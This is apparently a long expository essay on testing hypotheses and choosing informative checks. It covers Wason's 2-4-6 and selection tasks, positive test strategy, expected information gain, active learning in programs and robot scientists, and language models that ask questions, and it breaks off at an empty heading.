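Even in this task, most random negative tests get the "no" that the tester expects, and ten of them would still leave about a 17% chance of missing the mistake. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, another reader imagines the task with ten numbers instead of three. Ten different numbers can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and only one is increasing, so anyone who tries random orders will almost certainly get only "no" answers. A useful negative test has to stay close to a case known to fit, as 2, 4, 7 does.

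### Searching among rules that nobody has thought of

Klayman and Ha's calculation concerns a single hypothesis, but someone doing the 2-4-6 task wants to find the right rule among a great many, most of which they haven't thought of. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, asked which tests are best for finding that rule.

The analysis begins with an ideal learner who can list every plausible rule and thinks them all equally likely. Each answer eliminates the rules that predicted the opposite answer. If only 1% of the rules predict a yes to some question, the answer will probably be no, which eliminates only that 1%. If half of the rules predict a yes, either answer eliminates half. An ideal learner should therefore ask questions that split the rules evenly, and has no reason to prefer positive tests.

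People can't work out which question would split all the possible rules in half, because they can keep only a few rules in mind. Navarro and Perfors show that a positive test is a good choice if the rules are mostly sparse, meaning that they cover fewer than half of the possible cases. For most cases, the answer under a sparse rule is no, so a randomly chosen case tends to leave too few rules on the yes side. Choosing a case that fits the rules you have in mind adds those rules to the yes side and brings the split closer to half.

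Perfors and Navarro (2009), in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, simulated a learner searching among 128 random rules. Each rule covered about a fifth of the 50 possible cases, and the learner could consider seven rules at a time. A random case would fit about 26 of the 128 rules. The expected number rises to about 31 if the case fits all seven rules the learner is considering, and falls to about 24 if it fits none of them. An ideal case would split the rules evenly, fitting 64, so testing a case that fits all seven is better than testing a random one but still far from ideal.

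In the simulation, positive tests eliminated rules faster than negative tests. They were almost as fast as the best strategy available to this learner, which was to begin with positive tests and switch to even splits once few rules were left. Questions that evenly split the seven rules the learner had in mind worked slightly better than positive tests for identifying the right rule. It is therefore fair to call the positive test strategy near optimal here, but not optimal. A learner who could see all 128 rules could halve them with each question and would need exactly seven questions.

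The argument relies on an answer's ability to eliminate rules the learner has never considered. Suppose the target is a set of single numbers, and you ask whether 12 belongs and hear yes. This rules out "Fibonacci numbers" (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), even if you have never thought of that rule. You benefit as long as you remember the answer and don't later propose a rule that conflicts with it. Navarro and Perfors admit it may seem odd to assume a poor memory for hypotheses and a perfect one for data. But people can write data down, as Wason's students did, whereas nobody can write down every possible rule.

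They also found that the argument for positive tests still holds when the rules are somewhat unreliable. When up to 10% of cases were exceptions, an even split was still best, and the reasoning about sparse rules still applied.

### Why would hypotheses be sparse?

Hypotheses don't logically have to be sparse. Every rule that covers few cases, such as "prime numbers", has an opposite that covers many, such as "numbers that are not prime". Across all possible rules, the average coverage is exactly half the cases.

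However, people favor some possible rules over others. Perfors and Navarro asked 16 people to list rules that pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. They listed 70 different rules, ranging from "even numbers" to "lively-feeling numbers". Of the rules that at least two people listed, 83% covered at most a fifth of the numbers. This is a small study of one topic, but its result fits how people classify other things. For example, dogs are a minority of animals, and few people have a word for all the others.

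Navarro and Perfors suggest a reason. A good category contains things that are more similar to each other than to everything else. They score a category as the average similarity between its members minus the average similarity between members and non-members. These averages can be unusually high or low in a small category because they involve only a few pairs, while in a large category the differences between pairs tend to cancel out.

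Among the digits from 0 to 9, for example, 2, 4 and 6 go together well, and 0, 2 and 7 go together badly. In both cases, the other seven digits make a mediocre category. If similarities were random, the standard deviation of the scores would be twice as large for three-digit categories as for seven-digit ones. Both the best and the worst categories are therefore mostly small, but people have no reason to remember the worst.

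Real similarities are not random, so Navarro and Perfors checked the idea against people's judgements of how similar numbers, countries and family relationships are. For 15 kinship terms, they scored all 32,768 possible categories. Those that scored above zero contained about half of the terms on average. As they raised the minimum score, the remaining categories became smaller. Sparsity thus depends on people being selective about which categories they use, so a programmer who gives a program some other set of rules would have to check whether those are sparse too.

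### Hypotheses that allow only one outcome

The sparsest useful hypotheses predict exactly one outcome. Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, considered hypotheses that each predict a single next event in a sequence. They proved that testing the predicted event maximises both the chance of refuting the current hypothesis and the expected information gain.

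Testing a case that fits a hypothesis can give you the best chance of refuting it. Suppose a sequence starts with 2, 4, and you give a probability of 0.5 to "add two", 0.3 to "double" and 0.2 to "square", which predict 6, 8 and 16. You can ask whether one particular number comes next. Asking about 6 refutes "add two" if the answer is no, which has a probability of 0.5. Asking about 8 refutes it only if the answer is yes, which has a probability of 0.3. Asking about 8 is never better for refuting "add two", because whenever 8 comes next, 6 does not, so asking about 6 would have refuted it too.

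The proof assumes that people make predictions in line with Bayes' rule and test the hypothesis they consider most probable. Four experiments by Austerweil and Griffiths support these assumptions. A simple Bayesian model fit people's predictions about number sequences, and when the experimenters changed how probable a hypothesis was beforehand, people changed which one they tested. However, the proof doesn't justify the way Wason's students tested their hypotheses, because it doesn't cover rules like his "increasing numbers", which allows endless ways of continuing 2, 4.

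Both papers defend only the positive test strategy, although they have "confirmation" in their titles. Perfors and Navarro say that bias in interpreting evidence is still a mistake.

### When the assumptions fail

Klayman and Ha think a hypothesis will usually cover about the right number of cases, because people won't put much trust in one they believe covers far too many or far too few. This is plausible for a familiar disease, where doctors know roughly how many patients to expect, but less so for a new problem. Wason's students had no idea how many triples the target rule covered, and nothing warned them that their hypotheses were too narrow.

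Positive tests are still more likely than negative tests to refute a hypothesis that covers more cases than the target but fewer than half of all cases. They can be less likely to refute one that is narrow and mostly right. Suppose the target covers 20% of cases and the hypothesis covers 5%, and nine out of ten cases the hypothesis covers are targets. A positive test then has a 10% chance of refuting the hypothesis, and a negative test has about a 16% chance. Someone who knew what share of cases each covered could tell without testing that the hypothesis missed some targets, but would still need negative tests, or a supply of known targets, to find out which.

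For positive tests to be the better choice, the target also has to be rare. If the target and the hypothesis each cover 80% of cases, a negative test is four times as likely as a positive test to refute the hypothesis. Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014), in *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*, give the example of living things that use oxygen. Most living things do, so checking another one that is expected to use oxygen will usually give the expected answer, which is uninformative.

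Klayman and Ha reply that people tend to treat the rarer outcome as the one to explain. If 80% of a population had some disease, researchers would probably study immunity, so the target would again be rare. This is a reasonable point about people, but a computer program will keep using whichever label its programmer called positive, even if that label applies to nearly everything.

Counting refutations also treats all errors as equally serious. A personnel director who worries more about hiring someone incompetent than about turning away someone good should check the people judged competent. With a dangerous infectious disease, missing a case is worse than treating someone unnecessarily, so doctors should recheck people who tested negative, even though they will find few errors. The emergency doctors who tested for heart failure and missed blood clots were in a similar position, because the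 rarer diagnosis was the dangerous one.

A tester who makes only positive tests can find false positives but not false negatives, however many tests they make. Klayman and Ha discuss a university that admits only applicants who meet its criteria. Staff can see which students fail, but not which rejected applicants would have succeeded. If they tighten the criteria after every failure, they may end up with criteria that are much too strict and never find out. To find out, they would have to admit some applicants they expected to fail, which is costly and hard to justify. Yudkowsky's warning applies here, and the sensible response is to add some negative tests while keeping the positive ones.

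### A program that learns from both kinds of error

The two kinds of error also need opposite repairs. A rule that admits a wrong case is too general and must be narrowed, while one that misses a right case is too specific and must be broadened. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, built a learning system around this distinction and named it Popper, after the philosopher.

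The system does inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules to explain a set of examples. It generates a rule and tests it on the examples. If the rule fails, the system uses the failure to exclude other rules, then repeats these steps with the rules that remain.

Cropper and Morel illustrate this with a system learning to find the last letter of a word. It is given two true examples, that "a" is the last letter of "laura" and "e" is the last letter of "penelope", and two false ones, that "m" is the last letter of "emma" and "e" is the last letter of "james". The system has eight candidate rules to search.

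The system first tries the rule "the first letter", which gives "l" and "p". The rule misses both right cases, so it is too specific. Adding a condition to a rule can only make it cover less, so the system also discards, without testing, two candidates that add a condition to "the first letter".

Next the system tries "the second letter". This happens to cover both right cases, since the second letter of "laura" is "a" and that of "penelope" is "e". But it also covers a wrong case, since the second letter of "emma" is "m", so the rule is too general. Adding an alternative can only make it cover more, so the system discards two candidates of the form "the second letter, or something else".

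The third rule the system tries, "reverse the word and take the first letter", passes every test, so the system has found the answer after testing three of the eight candidates. A rule can also fail in both ways at once, like the overlapping hypotheses in Klayman and Ha's analysis, and the system then discards candidates in both directions.

This saves more effort when there are more candidates. In two of Cropper and Morel's experiments, the system searched about a million possible rules in one and about 10 million billion in the other. They report that learning from failures greatly improved the system's performance, and that the system could beat existing ones on accuracy and speed. It tries smaller sets of rules before larger ones, and they prove that it returns the smallest set that fits the examples.

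The Popper system treats refutation as final, though the philosopher Karl Popper did not think refutation could be final in practice. A single mislabeled example may cause the system to permanently discard the correct rule and many similar ones. Cropper and Morel acknowledge that their version cannot handle such errors. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes a later version, Noisy Popper, which modifies the constraints to handle them.

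The system also relies on somebody else to supply its examples. It chooses which rule to try next, but it can only find errors that those examples reveal. If one of Wason's students had made only positive tests of "going up in twos" and given the results to the system, every example would have been a right case that the rule already covered, and the rule would have passed.

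## How can the value of a check be calculated before it is made?

Before running a test, a tester with several rules in mind can work out what each rule predicts for a new case, and so how likely each answer is. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication to turn this into a measure of how much an experimenter should expect to learn from an experiment. He meant it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

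### Entropy and expected information gain

The measure starts with entropy, which expresses how uncertain somebody is. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

Entropy = p₁ × log₂(1 ÷ p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1 ÷ p₂) + …

Entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits, because it takes three halvings to get from eight to one. If there are two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain.

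Expected information gain is the entropy before a test minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability. A single result can leave you more uncertain, as when a surprising result makes a doctor doubt a diagnosis they were fairly sure of, but the average entropy after the test is never higher than the entropy before it.

The same quantity has a second formula, which is often easier to use:

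Expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once you know which hypothesis is true

If every hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no, knowing the true hypothesis would tell you the answer, so the second term is zero and the gain equals your uncertainty about the answer. If the probability of yes is q, the gain is q × log₂(1 ÷ q) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − q)). This is zero when you already know the answer and highest, at 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely. Testing the middle dose of a drug and discarding half the range follows this rule.

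### Four rules for 2-4-6

Suppose you have just learned that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule in Wason's task. You give a probability of 0.4 to "even numbers increasing by two", 0.3 to "increasing by two", 0.2 to "increasing" and 0.1 to "all even". The table compares four triples you could try next.

| Triple | Rules that predict a yes | Probability of a yes | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | All four | 1 | 0 bits |
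| 6-4-2 | All even | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| 2-4-7 | Increasing | 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| 1-3-5 | Increasing by two; increasing | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The full calculation for 1-3-5 gives the same result. Your entropy before the test is 1.85 bits. If the answer is yes, "increasing by two" has probability 0.6 and "increasing" has 0.4, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the answer is no, "even numbers increasing by two" has probability 0.8 and "all even" has 0.2, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. The average is 0.85 bits, 1 bit less than before the test. You can then identify the rule with one more test, using 2-4-7 if the answer was yes or 6-4-2 if it was no.

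The triple 1-3-5 is a negative test of the first rule and a positive test of the second. Someone who is considering several rules at once therefore can't follow the advice to make negative tests, or positive ones, without first choosing a rule to test. Even if they choose the leading rule, three of the four triples are negative tests of it, and the best of these is worth more than twice as much as the worst.

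These values depend on the starting probabilities, which are invented for this example. If you gave "increasing" a probability of 0.5, 2-4-7 would be worth one bit.

### The test most likely to refute the favourite

In that example, 1-3-5 is also the triple most likely to refute the leading rule, but the two aims can lead to different checks. Suppose an engineer knows that a pipeline has one leak, somewhere in its nine sections. An old repair makes section 1 the leading suspect, with a probability of 0.2, and each of the others has a probability of 0.1.

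Inspecting section 1 alone has a 0.8 chance of refuting the leading hypothesis, that the fault is in section 1, but it gains only 0.72 bits because the likely result leaves eight sections to search. A pressure test of sections 1 to 4 together has only a 0.5 chance of refuting that hypothesis, but it gains 1 bit because it leaves either four sections or five. An engineer who always chose the check most likely to refute the leading hypothesis would therefore inspect section 1 and gain less information.

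Austerweil and Griffiths proved that the two aims coincide for questions about one event at a time. Their proof doesn't cover the pressure test, which checks four sections at once.

### Other ways of scoring a test

Probability gain, which Jonathan Baron proposed in 1985, is how much you can expect a test to raise your chance of guessing correctly if you always guess the most probable hypothesis. Impact is how much you can expect a test to change the probabilities of the hypotheses, on average, counting rises and falls alike. Klayman and Ha reasoned in terms of impact when they multiplied each possible change in confidence by its probability.

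In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Meder, Crupi and Nelson (2022) give an example in which information gain and probability gain lead to different choices. Someone must classify a specimen as species A, which has a probability of 70%, or species B, and can look at either its claw or its eye.

- The claw has two forms. One, with a probability of 57%, leaves A at 51%, and the other raises A to 95%.
- The eye also has two forms. One, with a probability of only 11%, lowers A to 19%, and the other raises A to 76%.

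Looking at the claw gains 0.19 bits, compared with about 0.10 for the eye. But A remains the better guess whatever the claw looks like, so the chance of being right stays at 70%. Looking at the eye occasionally changes the guess to B, which raises the overall chance of being right to 77%. Impact, like information gain, is higher for the claw, which changes the probability of A by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.11 for the eye.

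Impact and information gain can also rank tests differently. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and there are two possible tests. The first always moves the probability of one hypothesis to either 0.7 or 0.3. The second has a 30% chance of settling the question and otherwise reveals nothing. The first test has the higher impact, with an average change in probability of 0.2 against 0.15, but the second has the higher information gain, at 0.30 bits against 0.12, because entropy falls faster as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

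When every hypothesis gives a definite yes or no, impact and information gain always rank the tests in the same order, since both peak when the answers are equally likely. Probability gain may be the same for two tests that those measures rank differently, as in the pipeline example, where both tests raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.2 to 0.3.

Meder and colleagues also describe a measure that resembles Popper's falsification. It uses Hartley entropy, the logarithm of the number of hypotheses not yet ruled out, so a test has value only if some answer would eliminate a hypothesis. Neither the claw nor the eye can rule out a species, so checking either is worthless by this measure, even though checking the eye would prevent some mistakes. This is a serious weakness in any field where tests are fallible.

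Of the other measures, probability gain suits someone who must decide after one test, while information gain makes more sense for someone who can keep testing. Experiments can show which measure people actually follow.

### Is free evidence always worth having?

Probability gain can't be negative, because you can always ignore the answer and keep your old guess. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the more general result that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of anyone who chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average outcome by their own values and probabilities.

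Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates this with a race between two horses that you think are equally likely to win. You can bet on either horse, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong, or you can keep your money. Without more evidence you should keep it, since either bet loses 50 cents on average. But suppose you can first hear an accurate weather forecast, with rain and sunshine equally likely. Horse A has a ¾ chance of winning in rain, and horse B has a ¾ chance in sunshine. Whatever the forecast, you can then bet on the likelier winner and gain an average of ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2, or 25 cents.

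Good's general result compares choosing after you learn which of several possible pieces of evidence, E, is true with choosing now:

Sum over each E of P(E) × (best expected utility given E) ≥ best expected utility now

The inequality holds because any action available now is still available later. The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever you learn, as with the claw. Evidence may not help on every occasion, since it may rain and horse B may still win.

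Neth points out that the proof assumes you are certain you will update by Bayes' rule. People have good reason to doubt that they will, and Neth argues that this doubt can make it rational to refuse free evidence. Suppose you think you might misunderstand what the forecast implies and bet on the wrong horse, a bet that loses $1.25 on average. If the chance of this mistake is more than one in six, you expect to do better by not hearing the forecast.

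Language models often update badly. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of biology experiments one at a time and asked how probable a related hypothesis was. Every model overreacted on average, and one changed its beliefs about eight times as much as the results justified. A designer who knows this can't use Good's theorem to show that more evidence will help the model. Neth adds that the theorem doesn't cover decisions about whether someone else should learn more before choosing, which is the kind of decision the designer faces.

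In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) makes a different objection. You are about to look at a wall that you are 99% sure is red, but there is a 1% chance that it is white and lit by a red lamp. Some philosophers hold that seeing a red wall gives you the evidence "the wall is red", not merely "the wall looks red". If you can get this evidence even when the wall is white, then looking will make you certain that the wall is red, whether it is red or white.

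Someone in that position knows beforehand that looking will raise their confidence, which is impossible in ordinary Bayesian updating. This can also cost them money. At 99% confidence, a bet that wins $1 if the wall is red and loses $200 if it is white is a bad bet, but they will accept it after looking.

In a second example from Das, the evidence is always true. A wall is probably red and made of sandalwood, but it might be painted white and lit by a red lamp, or it might be ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. If you can't tell when your eyes or nose have failed to give you knowledge, your confidence that the wall is red sandalwood rises from 0.99 to at least about 0.995, whatever its actual color and material.

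Both cases depend on a disputed view of evidence. If you learn only that the wall looks red, your confidence stays at 99% and Good's theorem still holds. A program can take the same precaution by recording its sensor's reading instead of what the reading seems to show.

### Two ways for a program to choose examples

Calculating expected information gain exactly requires a list of hypotheses with probabilities, which many learning programs don't have. Uncertainty sampling is a substitute that takes less computation. The program selects the example whose label it can predict with the least confidence, so a program that sorts email might request a label for a message with a 51% chance of being spam. Li, Chang and Garcia note in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) that when answers are yes or no and every hypothesis predicts a definite answer, uncertainty sampling is the same as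 maximising expected information gain.

Query by committee uses several models that all fit the labels collected so far. Each model predicts the label of every unlabelled example, and the next example to be labelled is the one on which the models disagree most. With ten models, an example that splits them five to five is chosen over one that splits them nine to one. The models represent the full list of hypotheses, so if their vote is evenly split, either label will rule out many hypotheses.

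Uncertainty sampling goes wrong when the answer would be unpredictable even to somebody who knew the truth. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a game of 20 Questions about a hidden celebrity. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but knowing who the celebrity is would still leave 0.88 bits, so asking the question gains 0.01 bits. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which only 0.17 would remain, so asking it gains 0.80. Uncertainty sampling would score the two questions almost equally. A committee of models can avoid this mistake if its members give probabilities, because ten models that all assign 50% do not disagree.

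### The robot scientist

Real experiments also differ in price, so the most informative one may not be the best choice. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) built a system that took price into account. They used it to identify which yeast genes were responsible for which steps in making a group of amino acids.

In each experiment, the robot took yeast with one gene missing, gave it nutrients and checked whether it grew. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, describes a strain that grew when given the compound prephenate but not when given chorismate, from which yeast normally makes prephenate. The missing gene was probably needed to convert chorismate to prephenate.

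According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight strains and nine nutrients, which it could supply singly or in pairs. Running all 360 possible experiments would have taken more than 180 days. The most expensive nutrient cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest.

Finding the cheapest complete plan is a problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*, describe the approximation that the program used instead. In outline:

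Expected total cost = cost of this experiment + average cost of the others × number still needed

The program estimated the cost of later experiments from the entropy that would remain after each possible result, and ran the experiment with the lowest expected total cost. Suppose that 1-3-5 costs $10 to test, 2-4-7 costs $2, and later tests cost $20 on average. Testing 1-3-5 would leave 0.85 bits of entropy on average, and testing 2-4-7 would leave 1.12. Adding $20 per remaining bit to the cost of each test gives a total of about $27 for 1-3-5 and about $24.50 for 2-4-7, so the program would test 2-4-7 even though it is less informative.

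King and colleagues report that this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The first comparison is more informative, since choosing at random sometimes means buying the very expensive nutrient for no reason. Craven quotes their finding that the robot needed about as many rounds of experiments as the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists.

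The robot discarded every hypothesis that conflicted with a result, as Popper recommended. But it chose experiments that would separate the remaining hypotheses cheaply, rather than trying to refute its leading hypothesis.

Biologists already knew the answers to this first task. King said in a Robohub interview, *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, that the 2004 system did no new science and did not yet automate the whole cycle. A successor, Adam, achieved both new science and full automation. In *The automation of science* (2009), King, Rowland and colleagues report that Adam generated and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. They confirmed its conclusions by hand. According to Craven's summary, 12 confirmed hypotheses had no earlier supporting evidence.

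### Language models that calculate before they ask

The robot scientist needed a detailed logical model of yeast before it could calculate anything. A language model can suggest both hypotheses and questions in ordinary language. Choudhury and colleagues combined this ability with Bayesian experimental design, which means choosing experiments by their expected value under a probability model. At each turn of 20 Questions, their method, BED-LLM, does the following:

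1. The language model lists possible answers, and the method removes any that conflict with earlier replies.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question, the model estimates how probable each reply would be if each listed answer were the right one.
4. The method calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best one.

Across all the models and topics tested, choosing questions by this calculation raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with asking the model for a good question. With GPT-4o and hidden animals, success rose from 45% to 93%. When GPT-4o saw the same kind of list of hypotheses but chose the question by its own judgement, it succeeded 70% of the time. Without the check for conflicts with earlier replies, success fell to 25%, below the original 45%, so the calculation helps only if the hypotheses agree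 with the evidence.

Igoe and colleagues applied the idea to biology. Each hypothesis was a claim such as "this drug reduces the activity of this gene in this kind of cancer cell", and the program could reveal the results of 16 related experiments one by one. They trained a model to give better probabilities and used it to calculate the gain from each experiment. The first experiment chosen this way gained 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for models that picked an experiment directly and 0.023 for a random choice. The trained model was no better than the others when it had to pick directly.

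That advantage may be overstated, because Igoe and colleagues measured the gains with a close relative of the model that had chosen the experiments. When they instead measured the probability given to the true conclusion, the calculated choices did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5's.

Doing these calculations at every turn is slow, so other researchers train models to ask good questions without them. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate a program that chose questions to maximise information gain. On puzzles about hidden electronic circuits, the model's success rate rose from zero to 93%. A model trained the same way to imitate random questions reached only 59%. The skill did not transfer to a new kind of puzzle.

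Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) had more success with transfer in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. They rewarded a model for using reasoning to find informative questions, and training on 20 Questions about animals also improved its play with plants, celebrities and countries. Training a version on guessing diseases improved its questioning of simulated patients, and its diagnostic accuracy in medical specialties outside its training rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. With only 92 cases, that difference could be partly luck.

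All the calculations so far look only one test ahead, a limitation that Kriz and colleagues also addressed. In one task, the model first had to collect information that was useless by itself but made later tests useful. A model rewarded for the gain over two steps learned to do this and identified diseases far better than one rewarded for the gain over one step.

### Why self-chosen data need correcting

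A program that selects the cases hardest for it to classify, so that an expert can label them, ends up with an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans. 900 are easy to read, and 1% of those show a disease. The other 100 are hard to read, and half of those show it, so 59 scans (5.9%) show the disease overall. If the program selects 80 hard scans and 20 easy ones for a radiologist to label, about 40 of the 100 will show the disease. Anyone who treated these 100 scans as a random sample would estimate the rate at about 40%.

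The standard correction weights each labelled scan by one divided by its chance of selection. A hard scan had an 80% chance, so it counts as 1.25 scans, and an easy scan had a 20 in 900 chance, so it counts as 45. The expected total is 40 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 45 = 59, which is correct.

The weighted total is right on average but unreliable in any one sample, because a single diseased scan from the easy group adds 45 to it. Weighting also requires every scan to have some chance of being selected. If the program never selects easy scans, weighting cannot reveal the disease among them. A designer can prevent this by having the program choose some scans at random.

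Bayesian updating over a complete list of hypotheses needs no correction for how the cases were chosen. If the rule is "increasing numbers", the answer to 1-3-5 is yes, regardless of who proposed the triple or why. The choice of cases causes problems when someone uses them to estimate how common something is, or when every available hypothesis is wrong and the program selects whichever best fits its unrepresentative cases.

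### When the truth is not on the list

Expected information gain measures progress only among the hypotheses you have listed. Suppose the real rule in the 2-4-6 task is "the last number is the largest". You test 1-3-5 and then 2-4-7, and get a yes both times. Of your four rules, only "increasing" survives, so its probability is now 1, your entropy is zero, and you calculate that every further test is worthless. Yet testing 4-2-7 would get a yes, which would show that the rule isn't "increasing".

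Kriz and colleagues produced this failure deliberately. They trained a model to play 20 Questions about animals, but calculated its rewards from a list of 100 mammals. "Is it a mammal?" therefore earned almost no reward, although it is a very good question when the answer could be any animal. The model did worse on animals that weren't mammals than it had before training. It was also worse at identifying mammals than a model trained on a list of all kinds of animals.

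A model can also remove the correct answer from its list of possibilities by mistake. In a word-guessing game, Li and colleagues' model listed the words that were still possible after each reply. In about 2% of games, it crossed out the right word, then repeated the same wrong guess until it ran out of turns.

BED-LLM reduces the risk by asking the language model for new hypotheses during the game, but Choudhury and colleagues found that models tend to be overconfident about a small number of possibilities. Another precaution is to reserve some probability for "none of these" and occasionally test a case on which all the listed hypotheses agree. The triple 8-10-12 is such a case. It was worth 0 bits in the table because all four rules predicted a yes, but a no would have refuted all four at once, which no answer to the other three triples could do.

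## Do people choose the most informative checks?

Hardly anyone calculates expected information gain before checking something, but people's choices might still be close to the ones that would maximize it. Psychologists have debated this mostly using another of Wason's puzzles, the 1966 selection task. Unlike the 2-4-6 task, where people have to think of a rule and ways to test it, the selection task gives them both, so they only have to choose which tests to run.

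### The four cards

Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. You can see A, K, 2 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether this rule is true: "If there is a vowel on one side, then there is an even number on the other side"?

The correct answer is A and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, and only these two cards could have that pair. Turning over the 2 can't refute the rule, because the rule also allows consonants with even numbers.

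Most people choose A alone, or A and 2. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and compared the four main choices for three kinds of rule. Abstract rules are about things like letters and numbers, everyday rules are about things like how someone travels to different places, and social rules are about what people must do.

| Cards chosen | Abstract rules (104 experiments) | Everyday rules (44) | Social rules (80) |
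|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| A and 2 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| A, 2 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| A and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

These percentages appear to leave out everyone who made a choice not listed in the table, which would inflate the share who chose correctly. In one experiment with an abstract rule and 351 participants, only 20 people (6%) chose the correct pair, while 138 made a choice that isn't in the table, including six who turned over nothing.

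People are also hard to talk out of their choices. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) describes a 1969 experiment in which Wason confronted participants with their mistake more and more directly, eventually turning over the equivalent of the 7 to reveal a vowel on the back. Even then, only 42% gave the correct answer at their last attempt.

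### Why turning over the 2 might be sensible

Oaksford and Chater argue that psychologists were judging these choices by the wrong standard. They suggest that people treat the rule as a general claim about the world and look for the most informative evidence about whether it is true, which isn't always the evidence that could refute it.

Their everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people feel sick. You can question someone who has eaten tripe (the A card), someone who hasn't (the K), someone who feels sick (the 2) or someone who feels well (the 7). You ask the first two how they feel and the other two whether they have eaten tripe.

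To calculate the value of each question, you need a rival hypothesis. Oaksford and Chater use the simplest one, that eating tripe makes no difference, and give each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. They also assume that both properties are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 have eaten tripe, and that 10% of the others feel sick anyway. If tripe always makes people sick, 190 people feel sick, and 100 of them have eaten it. If tripe makes no difference, 100 people feel sick, and only 10 of them have eaten it. The expected information gains are then:

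| Person questioned | Card | What you find out | Chance if tripe always causes sickness | Chance if it makes no difference | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | Feels sick | 100% | 10% | 0.76 bits |
| Feels sick | 2 | Has eaten tripe | 53% | 10% | 0.16 bits |
| Feels well | 7 | Has eaten tripe | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| Has not eaten tripe | K | Feels sick | 10% | 10% | 0 bits |

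There is only a 5% chance that the answer from the person who feels well will refute the hypothesis. Otherwise, you learn that a healthy person hasn't eaten tripe, and the probability of your hypothesis rises from 50% to 53%. The sick person's answer can't refute the hypothesis, but it will change the probability to either 84% or 34%. Someone who can question only two people should therefore choose the tripe eater and the sick person, which corresponds to the "wrong" answer of A and 2.

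This depends on both properties being rare. If half of the town had eaten tripe and half of those who hadn't felt sick, questioning the person who feels well would gain 0.31 bits, the same as questioning the tripe eater, while questioning the sick person would gain only 0.02. When the two rates are equal, questioning the well person becomes more informative than questioning the sick person once the rates exceed about one in five. Klayman and Ha had earlier reached a similar conclusion about positive tests.

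Oaksford and Chater don't claim that people do this arithmetic in their heads. Innate or learned habits could lead to the same choices if those habits suit a world where most of the properties people ask about are rare.

### Does the calculation explain what people do?

Oaksford and Chater compared their model with 34 versions of the abstract task, which 845 people had completed. On average, 89% turned over the equivalent of the A, 62% the 2, 25% the 7 and 16% the K. The model's average information gains for those cards were 0.76, 0.20, 0.09 and 0 bits, respectively.

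The match is less impressive than it looks, because Oaksford and Chater assumed part of the order instead of predicting it. They averaged only over probabilities at which the 2 is more informative than the 7. A better test is to change how common the properties are and see whether people's choices change too.

In experiments published in 1994, Kris Kirby varied how many numbers a rule applied to. Participants had to check whether a computer had made mistakes in producing cards with a number on one side and a plus or minus on the other. The rule required a plus on the back of certain numbers. When it applied to 1%, 50% and 90% of the numbers, 40%, 53% and 61% of participants, respectively, turned over the minus card, the equivalent of the 7 in Wason's selection task.

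Kirby had predicted this increase by assuming that people look only for mistakes, since a minus is more likely to have a mistake on its other side when the rule covers more numbers. Oaksford and Chater's model also accounts for changes Kirby hadn't predicted, such as a fall from 91% to 80% in the share of participants who turned over a number that the rule covered. However, Oaksford and Chater had to assume that participants believed the computer made errors 1% of the time, although Kirby had told them it was 10%.

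Another experiment used 15 black shapes and 15 white ones. Participants could ask to see shapes of either colour to test "All the triangles are black". Everyone asked for all 15 white shapes, any of which might have been a triangle, and nobody asked for more than nine black ones. Oaksford and Chater point out that black wasn't rare, so their model favours the white shapes. But participants saw the results of their choices as they went along. Khemlani (2018) notes in *50 years of the selection task* that such feedback leads people to switch to potential counterexamples, so the feedback, rather than rarity, may explain the choices.

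### Objections to the calculation

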